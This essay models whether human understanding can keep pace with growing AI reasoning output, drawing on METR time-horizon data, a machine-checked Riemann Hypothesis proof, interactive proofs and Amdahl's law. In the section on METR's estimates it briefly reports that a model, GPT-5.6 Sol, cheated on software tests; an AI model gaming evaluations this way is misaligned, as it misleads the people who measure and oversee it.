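# Constant-factor and growth-rate models of human understanding as AI reasoning accelerates

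## The question and the terms it needs

Constant-factor and growth-rate models of human understanding describe how well people can keep up with the reasoning that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce. These systems write proofs, computer programs and research analyses, and newer ones can carry out longer pieces of work than older ones. They can also explain things to people. For example, a reader who gets stuck on a step of a proof can ask for a simpler account, an example or the missing background. In a constant-factor model, this help multiplies the speed at which people come to understand by a fixed number. In a growth-rate model, it makes their understanding grow at a faster rate year after year. The two models can give similar predictions for months and then diverge widely.

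Suppose a mathematician can follow ten pages of new argument a day, and a machine writes ten pages a day. Without help, her pace stays the same, while the machine's output doubles every four months. On the first day, she gets a tool that explains the arguments so well that she can follow a hundred pages a day. She can then keep up with the machine for about thirteen months. After two years the machine writes 640 pages a day, and after three years it writes 5,120, of which she can follow 2 per cent. Without the tool she could follow 0.2 per cent. The tool still lets her follow ten times as much, but the share she can follow now halves every four months, as it would without the tool.

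AI reasoning output (A) is the amount of machine-made argument that someone would have to follow to understand it. Understanding (U) is what people can explain, apply and adapt without the machine, measured in the same units as A. This requires more than verification, which establishes only that a result is correct. Pages are an adequate unit for examples, but an hour of an unaided expert's reading is probably better for real work because pages differ so much in density.

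Both A and U can be stocks or flows. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as all the machine-written proofs in existence; a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as today's new pages. With her tool, the mathematician understands a steady flow of a hundred pages a day, so her stock of understood pages grows linearly, by 36,500 every year. The machine's output grows exponentially, which means by the same proportion in every period, and the doubling time is how long it takes to grow by a factor of two. A doubling time of four months means three doublings, or a factor of eight, in a year. At 4 per cent growth a year, doubling takes almost 18 years.

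### Level effects and growth effects

The same distinction appears in the economics of national income. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow modelled an economy that saves and invests a fixed share of its income in machinery and other capital. If the country doubles that share, capital per worker rises, and income grows faster for some years. But each additional machine adds less income than the one before it, while wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines. Eventually the higher investment is only enough to maintain the larger stock. Income is then higher than it would have been, but it grows at its old rate, which depends on technical progress that the model takes as given. In a common textbook version, where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the saving rate raises income per head by about 41 per cent in the long run but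 does not change its long-run growth rate.

Robert Lucas, in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988), called the two possible outcomes a "level effect" and a "growth effect". A level effect raises a quantity by a fixed factor without changing its long-run growth rate, while a growth effect changes that rate. Lucas also built a model with a growth effect, in which the time people spend building skills determines the economy's long-run growth rate. The two effects are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data, because a level effect also speeds up growth while the economy moves to its higher path.

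Many tools for thinking seem to have had level effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes most new technologies as at best a one-off multiplier on researchers' productivity. Its example is the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. The copier saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's own engineers develop the next copier, but that feedback loop was so weak that it died out almost at once.

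A different tool only doubles the mathematician's pace at first, to 20 pages a day, but her pace then doubles every six months. After a year she reads 80 pages a day, still fewer than the 100 she read with the tenfold tool. After two years she reads 320, far more than 100 and half of what the machine writes. After three years she reads 1,280, but that is only a quarter of the machine's output, because her pace doubles every six months and the machine's doubles every four. A growth effect stops the share from falling only if it raises the growth rate of U to at least that of A.

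### Three measures of the comprehension gap

The comprehension gap is how far U falls short of A, and there are at least three reasonable ways to measure it. Coverage is the share of AI reasoning output that people understand, U divided by A. Backlog is the amount they have yet to understand, A minus U. Lag is how long ago A was at U's current level.

Take a stock of AI reasoning that stands at 100 units and doubles every four months, and suppose that people understand 50 of those units. Coverage is 50 per cent, the backlog is 50 units, and the lag is four months, since A stood at 50 four months ago. Two years later A has reached 6,400. The gap then depends on the path that understanding has taken (the numbers are invented):

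| Path of understanding | U after two years | Coverage | Backlog | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months, like A | 3,200 | 50% | 3,200 | 4 months |
| Doubles every eight months | 400 | 6% | 6,000 | 16 months |
| Grows by 50 units a year | 150 | 2% | 6,250 | about 22 months |
| Grows so that the backlog stays at 50 | 6,350 | 99% | 50 | about 1 day |

When U and A grow at the same rate, coverage and lag stay constant while the backlog grows exponentially, here by a factor of 64. An observer could call this situation stable based on coverage and lag, or runaway based on the backlog. The backlog is the relevant measure if every result that nobody understands carries some risk of its own, while the lag is more relevant to whether experts can still judge the newest work. Holding the backlog constant is a severe standard, because people would have to understand very nearly everything.

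While A grows exponentially, the lag equals the doubling time of A multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of (1/coverage). Each halving of coverage therefore adds one doubling time to the lag. A fall in coverage from 50 to 6 per cent can sound mild when expressed as a delay of 16 months. This relationship does not hold if growth is linear. If A grows from zero by 100 units a year and U by 50, coverage stays at one half, but the lag is five years after one decade and ten years after two decades.

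### How fast machine reasoning grows

No standard measure of A exists. The best-known series on the pace of AI tracks the length of tasks and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs AI models on the same tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this number, the 50 per cent time horizon, and put its doubling time at about seven months since 2019.

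The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which years are fitted. After enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These correspond to yearly growth factors of roughly 3.6, 7 and 17. Over two years, the slowest rate would multiply the horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, as the old set had given 109 days for the period from 2024.

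Errors in the human times seem to do less harm to the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variant, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Here too, the level can change without the growth rate, because multiplying every point on an exponential curve by the same number leaves its doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

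The newest estimates in the series are also the least reliable. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. Estimates below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimate of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66.

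On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of tests under a title that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. It gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had suggested that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. The examples above use four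 months because it lies between the extremes.

The growth rate may have risen. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate: since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own capability index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If the acceleration lasts, it is a growth effect on the machine side. Outsiders can hardly check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate needed far more and better concrete evidence, Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked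 out. Should they be?* (2026). The cause is also disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### From task length to reasoning output

Using any of these doubling times as the growth rate of A is an assumption, and A could grow faster or slower. A time horizon describes the difficulty of a single task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them out, but anyone who wants to understand the solutions has a thousand pieces of argument to follow. A can therefore grow while the time horizon stays the same, because companies run more copies of their models. A could also grow more slowly than the horizon, because a task that takes a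 person a week may end in a proof whose idea an expert can grasp in an hour, and much of the work along the way may be routine that nobody needs to follow.

Another objection, which Witkin makes in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program can score every one of them automatically and none involves dealing with other agents. Naam compares the benchmark with records of real research work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, he puts the length of task that AI can manage at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes inside Google. Projections from the benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If that ratio were constant, the doubling time would be unaffected, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*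 estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026.

Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability exists on which each additional unit always means the same amount of improvement, so whether capability is "improving exponentially" depends on the scale one picks. This is a reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of capability. The quantity A avoids the problem in principle because it is an amount of argument, which one could count, but the time horizon is only a proxy for that count.

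### The growth of human effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare machines and people more directly, by the amount of research effort each supplies. They estimate that efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability each year, and that growth in computing hardware multiplies this by another 2.5. They conclude that if these trends hold until AI supplies as much research effort as people do, AI research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year. They put the growth of human research effort at no more than 4 per cent a year and expect population growth, now about 1 per cent and declining, to limit it eventually.

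They describe the machine side as growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of a 2,400 per cent annual increase to a 4 per cent one. Comparing doubling times, 79 days for the machines and almost 18 years for people, gives a smaller ratio of about 80. Both ratios compare growth in effort, which is an input, so neither measures A or U. The 25-fold estimate also assumes that the share of computing used for research stays roughly constant.

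When technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, it is as if the people had slowed down. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with the same inventions, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

METR's longest doubling time, 196 days, is about a thirtieth of the 18 years that human research effort takes to double. If understanding grew only as fast as that effort, and A as fast as the time horizon, coverage would halve roughly every seven months on METR's slowest estimate and every three months on its fastest. People would then fall behind on any of these estimates, and the uncertainty about A would affect only how soon. U would have to grow much faster to prevent this, and adding researchers alone will not achieve that.

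## Checking a result and understanding it

Checking a result can take far less work than understanding it, so whether people can keep up with AI reasoning depends on which they have to do. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. In November 2026 a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Several checking programs accepted the proof, although he did not fully understand it.

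### Understanding as ability

In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) defines understanding mathematics as having the abilities that let one reason with it successfully. The definition builds on the way a teacher would probably explain her claim that a student understands complex analysis, by listing the problems he can solve and the theorems he can state and apply. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step, and could also find the proof or others like it.

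One of his examples concerns numbers that are the sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also such a sum (4² + 7²), and the same is true of every such pair. One proof multiplies a² + b² by c² + d² and rearranges the terms into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone who knows school algebra can check it, but the final expression seems arbitrary. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each of these has a norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore also a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

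Both proofs establish the theorem, but a reader who understands the one with norms can also extend it. If she replaces i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². A reader who has only checked the algebra has no obvious way to find this extension.

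Avigad observes that mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. They can also understand much of an argument before it is a complete proof. The geometer William Thurston recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because they followed its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details turned out to contain a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor later closed.

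Mathematicians often rely on trust, using results they have neither checked nor understood. As a graduate student, Thurston learned that he could cite a generally accepted theorem without reading its proof. This practice looked suspicious but worked because someone in the field could explain the theorem when he asked. Such trust lets people build on a correct result, but it depends on someone else having understood or checked it.

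Avigad's definition allows the abilities to belong to a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a whole community. U is narrower because it counts only what people can do without the machine. Without that condition, anyone with access to a good enough explainer would count as understanding everything it could explain, and the comprehension gap would vanish by definition. The condition is strict, though. Mathematicians think with books, paper and software, and a person who can extend an argument only with a computer surely understands something.

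Understanding also comes in degrees, so a page count makes U look more precise than it is. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, objected to Thurston that understanding has many levels, and that a mathematician of his power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Any measurement of U therefore has to specify a level first. Coverage might be 50 per cent if understanding means following the main idea of a proof, and 5 per cent if it means being able to extend the proof to a new case.

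### One person's understanding and a community's

Thurston thought that mathematical knowledge existed mainly in the minds and social connections of the people working on a topic, and that written documents only supported it. Within a subfield, one person can often explain a significant new theorem to another in minutes. Presenting the same proof in a talk takes an hour, and the written version is a 15- or 20-page paper that takes specialists hours or days to read.

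Explanations take longer for listeners outside the subfield. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they would begin to understand them. Other parts were quicker to explain to the analysts. The time it takes the same person to explain the same argument can therefore vary by a factor of 30 with the listener's background.

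A community can understand more than any of its members. If ten experts each understand a different tenth of a proof, together they can explain any step. But adapting the proof to a new problem may require someone who understands how the parts depend on each other.

Communities can also lose understanding, even while the published theorems remain. Early in his career Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years many mathematicians left the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. By 1994 he believed that few people understood anything close to what had been the state of the art in those early years. He blamed his own difficult papers, which assumed background that most readers lacked, and the impression that he would leave no results for others to prove. He did not think the interesting questions had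 run out. This is one man's account of his own field.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The points where this function equals zero determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Under the hypothesis, all these points except a well-understood set lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page statement, and published the proof itself only in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

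Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file without error. He also ran the proof through two independently written checkers, one of which took about 28 minutes and the other just over three. Hindustan Times had expected the review to take weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof as correct on 21 November, one day after the release.

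*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some further checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass over the complete proof by Lean's own checker. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

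Alpöge understands some of the argument. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and looked for a substitute for a technique that does not work with whole numbers. The substitute was a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long it had to be. But Mint reports that he admits to "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood" of the surrounding mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists higher-rank automorphic forms, a specialised part of number theory, among his weak points. He took his account of Claude's parts from a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it might make no sense.

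Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that he normally reads a paper, decides whether he believes every line, and at the end should know why the result is true. In this case the computer has done the checking, so he has good reason to believe the result but still has to work to understand it. Machine checking produces none of the understanding that at least the human checker used to gain from checking.

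Reading the original file would not be a practical remedy. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one reading takes about 12 years. But on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, published a version 99.6 per cent shorter, as well as a longer one that is easier to read. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the shortened proof keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent checks. The reading times below use the same assumptions for all three versions:

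| Version | Lines | Time for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | about 12 years |
| Readable short version, 25 November | about 300,000 | about 52 working days |
| Compact version, 25 November | about 76,000 | about 13 working days |

A counts only what someone would have to follow in order to understand, so it excludes most of the original lines. Alpöge said the code contained a lot of obvious junk, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Using the raw output to measure A would overstate it more than 200-fold. Even the short versions give only a rough idea of the effort, because a line that takes five seconds to read may take far longer to understand, and the readable version is four times as long as the compact one.

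People had begun writing explanations by the end of November. Rubinstein's draft notes explain the basic argument in 15 steps and connect the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, two much-studied objects in number theory. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. A whole number divisible by a million, for instance, is either zero or at least a million in size. Two full-length expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and Root.cz notes that no independent person had reviewed either in full. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need 169 working days to follow the longer one and 116 to follow the shorter.

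A separate proof attempt has almost the opposite problem. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it. Masullo can presumably explain the argument, but nobody has yet established that it is correct.

Alpöge's proof is already useful to people who do not understand it. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming some form of the generalised hypothesis. Those theorems no longer need the assumption where the new proof covers it. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further functions, although nobody had yet fully confirmed this independently. Extending a method is the kind of ability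 Avigad has in mind, but it adds to U only if people could do it without the machine.

Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited to release the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof does not explain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions. But waiting would have kept other experts from starting to explain the proof, and one of them wrote the first 15-step account within days.

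### From a proof to a textbook

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides the route from an open problem to settled knowledge into five stages. First someone generates a proof, and then someone verifies it. In the third stage, exposition, an author writes it up so that others can follow it. The community then accepts the result by refereeing it, publishing it and using it in other work. Finally, in canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof to replace the first one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao calls the last three stages digestion.

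He expects proofs to pile up between the stages. In an invented example, AI systems generate 100 proofs a month and software verifies 90 of them. People write readable accounts of 20, journals accept ten, and two eventually reach the textbooks. The number of verified proofs without a readable account grows by 70 a month. If better software verifies all 100, that number grows by 80 a month, and still only two reach the textbooks. Speeding up one stage gets more proofs into the textbooks only if that stage is the slowest.

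The best controlled evidence that Tao cites concerns the first stage. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on new research problems, mathematicians contributed ten problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Four AI systems attempted them, and experts graded the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. Ten problems are a small sample, and a problem counted as solved if any of the four systems passed, so the result does not give the success rate of a single system. The test also relied on people for grading, and the cost of their work does not fall when computing gets cheaper.

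Outside such tests, people often do not volunteer to check proofs. Tao reports that websites such as the Erdős problems database, which collects open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has offered to check and vouch for the proof. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to do so.

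Work got further on the unit distance problem, Erdős's question of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved his conjecture, and nine mathematicians wrote a short human version of the argument. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Most would surely need fewer than nine people to write a human version, but even one expert per result would mean about 700 experts, each with the right background.

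AI can also help with exposition, and Tao expects it to improve considerably. He finds that AI-written proofs currently often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. He also warns that a text can be too polished. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the author struggled, and a text without such signs may be hard to learn from even if it is easy to read. He considers canonicalization the stage that AI can least optimise, because it requires people to broadly agree on what matters.

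Tao would not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if it has been formally verified. By this standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it, although nobody has found an error in it. The standard depends on a view of what mathematics is for, and people who mainly want to know whether a statement is true can reasonably reject it.

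His sequence also leaves out the work that comes before a claim exists, as *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out. Before Alan Turing could write his 1936 paper on computation, he had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. People who understand a field can see such possibilities, and counting the existing proofs they have digested would not measure this ability.

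### Why checking can stay cheap for people

A Lean proof can grow enormously without giving people much more to check. Each statement in Lean is a type, much like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to check that the expression has the type the theorem requires. People then have to trust the kernel, look at the list of axioms and read the statement of the theorem.

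For the Riemann Hypothesis, that statement is short: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number other than 1 or a negative even integer, then that number's real part is 1/2. A number theorist can read this in a minute, though she also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Alpöge's theorem uses exactly the definition of the hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, and the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Using the existing definition matters because the kernel would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

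Because the kernel could contain a bug, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint.

Getting a proof into Lean can be harder than checking it there. *Turing Agent* (2026), which presents an AI system for this work, describes verification as one of the defining bottlenecks of mathematical discovery. The system has to translate research-level statements, break long proofs into parts, keep track of how the parts depend on each other and leave no gaps. But machines can increasingly do this, and Lean's kernel will catch any invalid step.

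Lean's kernel still has to go through the whole proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier can avoid even this by asking random questions of a prover with far more computing power. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992), shows how this works. Suppose a prover claims that H is the sum of a polynomial g(x₁, …, xₙ) over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The calculation uses a finite number system in which ordinary algebra works.

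1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up over all the other variables and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in x₁ alone.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. She then picks a random number r₁ and asks the prover to show that the remaining sum, with x₁ fixed at r₁, equals g₁(r₁).
3. They repeat this for each variable. At the end the verifier needs only the value of g at a single random point, which she computes herself.

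If H is wrong, the prover must send a false polynomial in the first round to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the random choice of r₁ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The same happens in each later round, until the verifier finds the error by its own calculation. The chance that the verifier accepts a false total is at most nd divided by the size of the number system. With 60 variables, degree 3 and a number system of 10¹⁸ elements, that chance is below one in a million billion. The full sum has more than 10¹⁸ terms and would take about 36 years to compute at a billion terms a second, while the verifier receives at most 240 numbers.

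She then knows that the total is right, but may not know why. An interactive proof can guarantee that the verifier learns nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described such zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a zero-knowledge proof exists for every statement that has a proof of manageable length. In principle, Alpöge could have convinced everyone that he had a valid Lean proof without showing them any of it.

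These methods need a precise statement to check, which many research analyses lack. The human work also still grows with the number of results, because someone has to read each theorem's statement, however short its proof. At ten minutes a statement, October's 706 results would take one person about 15 working days. If the number of results doubled every four months, the same job two years later would take almost four working years, which is still manageable for a community. If the proofs became longer but the number of theorems stayed the same, the human work would hardly grow.

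For formal mathematics, then, people can probably keep up with verification for a long time, even if A grows exponentially. Whether their understanding can keep up too depends on how much faster they can learn with better explanations.

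## Tools that multiply the rate of understanding by a constant

In the constant-factor model, AI systems at first produce a₀ units of new reasoning a month, and this output grows exponentially at a rate g, so after t months it is a₀e^(gt) units a month. People can understand at most k units a month without help. A tool that explains the reasoning multiplies this limit by a constant m, raising it to mk.

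People keep up for as long as a₀e^(gt) is below mk. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the date t* at which output passes their capacity:

t* = ln(mk/a₀) / g

Without the tool, m is 1 and the date is ln(k/a₀)/g. Since ln(mk/a₀) equals ln(m) + ln(k/a₀), the tool delays the date by ln(m)/g. This delay doesn't depend on k or a₀, so experts who start far ahead of the machines gain the same number of months from a given tool as experts who can barely keep up.

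The formula is easier to read in terms of the doubling time of AI output. The delay equals that doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of m, so each doubling of m buys one doubling time. The table uses doubling times of four and seven months, both within the range of METR's estimates for task length:

| Multiplier m | Delay if output doubles every 4 months | Delay if output doubles every 7 months |
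|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months |

To gain ten years, m would have to be about 145,000 with the slower growth and about a billion with the faster. An error in m also has a limited effect on a forecast. Assuming that a tool multiplies the rate of understanding by ten, when it really multiplies it by twenty, makes the forecast date wrong by one doubling time.

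The delay is the same even for people who have already fallen behind. Suppose the mathematician who follows ten pages a day gets her tenfold tool only when the machine writes 40 pages a day. She can then follow 100, and the machine's output, which doubles every four months, passes that a little over five months later. She had fallen behind eight months before she got the tool, so the total delay is again about 13 months. A tool that multiplied her pace by less than four would not have let her catch up.

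Adding researchers hardly changes the result. If k grew by 4 per cent a year, the highest rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider for human research effort, the tenfold tool would gain us about a week more.

### After output passes capacity

Once output exceeds mk, the share of new output that people understand is mk divided by a₀e^(gt), which equals e^(−g(t − t*)). A larger multiplier m delays t*, the date the decline starts, but the share then falls at rate g whatever m is. This is why the mathematician's share halved every four months both with and without her tool.

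In this model, the tool's benefit looks permanent on two measures and temporary on a third. Coverage of new output stays m times as high as it would be without the tool. Monthly understanding falls another month behind monthly output every month, but with a tenfold tool the lag is always 13 months shorter. The tool's proportional effect on the backlog, however, fades away.

The tool's effect on the mathematician's backlog shrinks quickly. In the original example, the machine starts by writing pages as fast as she can understand them without the tool, and it writes about 109,000 pages in two years of 30-day months. She understands 7,200 of them without the tool and about 47,700 with it, so the tool cuts her backlog by 40 per cent. The reduction is 8 per cent after three years and a quarter of 1 per cent after five. After five years she understands over eight times as many pages as she would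 have without the tool, but still only a tiny part of the 57 million the machine has written.

The model treats every page as equally worth understanding. People would surely try to pick the most important pages, and if a small part of the output contains most of the important ideas, understanding only a small share of it may do little harm for a long time. But they have to recognise the important pages without having understood the others, and the number of pages to choose from also doubles every four months.

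### How large the multiplier might be

The tools that educational researchers have tested have multipliers far below ten. In *AI-assisted learning in exercise physiology*, students who used a purpose-built GPT tutor gained an average of 3.38 points, about 1.7 times the control group's 1.97. If their speed of understanding rose by the same factor, they could keep up with output that doubles every four months for about three months longer. The study did not assign students at random, so the tutor may not have caused the whole difference.

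Other results are smaller. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* describes a month-long course on electric circuits in which 144 students had personalised guidance from a tutoring system and 148 studied online without it. The guided students improved about 1.2 times as much, a factor that would gain about one month. The review found no significant difference in three comparisons between adaptive tutoring systems and simpler ones.

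These figures measure m only indirectly, because they compare how much students learned. That is the same as comparing speeds only if both groups spent the same time and each point took equal effort. The students were also learning settled material that teachers already knew how to present. An expert reading a new machine-written proof has no textbook to consult, so a good explainer might help her much more, but it might also explain the new parts worse.

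### Amdahl's law as a limit on the multiplier

Even a perfect explainer may not make m arbitrarily large, because it speeds up only some of the work of understanding. Computer designers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs did data management housekeeping, which seemed impossible to run in parallel. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

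His paper contains no equation, but the usual formula is short. If a fraction s of the work cannot be sped up and the rest goes n times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

m = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/s. Half of Amdahl's 40 per cent is 20 per cent, which gives a limit of 5. A third is about 13 per cent, which gives 7.5, close to the top of his range.

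Suppose a proof takes a reader ten hours to understand. She spends eight of them looking up definitions, filling in skipped steps and decoding notation. An AI tutor can speed up all of this work. She spends the other two reconstructing the argument and trying it on a case of her own, which nobody can do for her. If the tutor makes the first part ten times as fast, she needs 2.8 hours and m is about 3.6. If it makes that part a hundred times as fast, she needs just under 2.1 hours and m is 4.8. With output doubling every four months, the first tutor gains a little over seven months and the second about nine. Even an instantaneous tutor would gain only about nine. For m to reach 100, the part the tutor cannot speed up would have to take no more than six minutes of the original ten hours.

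The one fifth in this example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share for understanding. It is also unclear which work belongs in that share. A tool could immediately supply the background that Thurston's analysts lacked, but they would still have to learn it, and it is uncertain how much a tool can shorten that learning.

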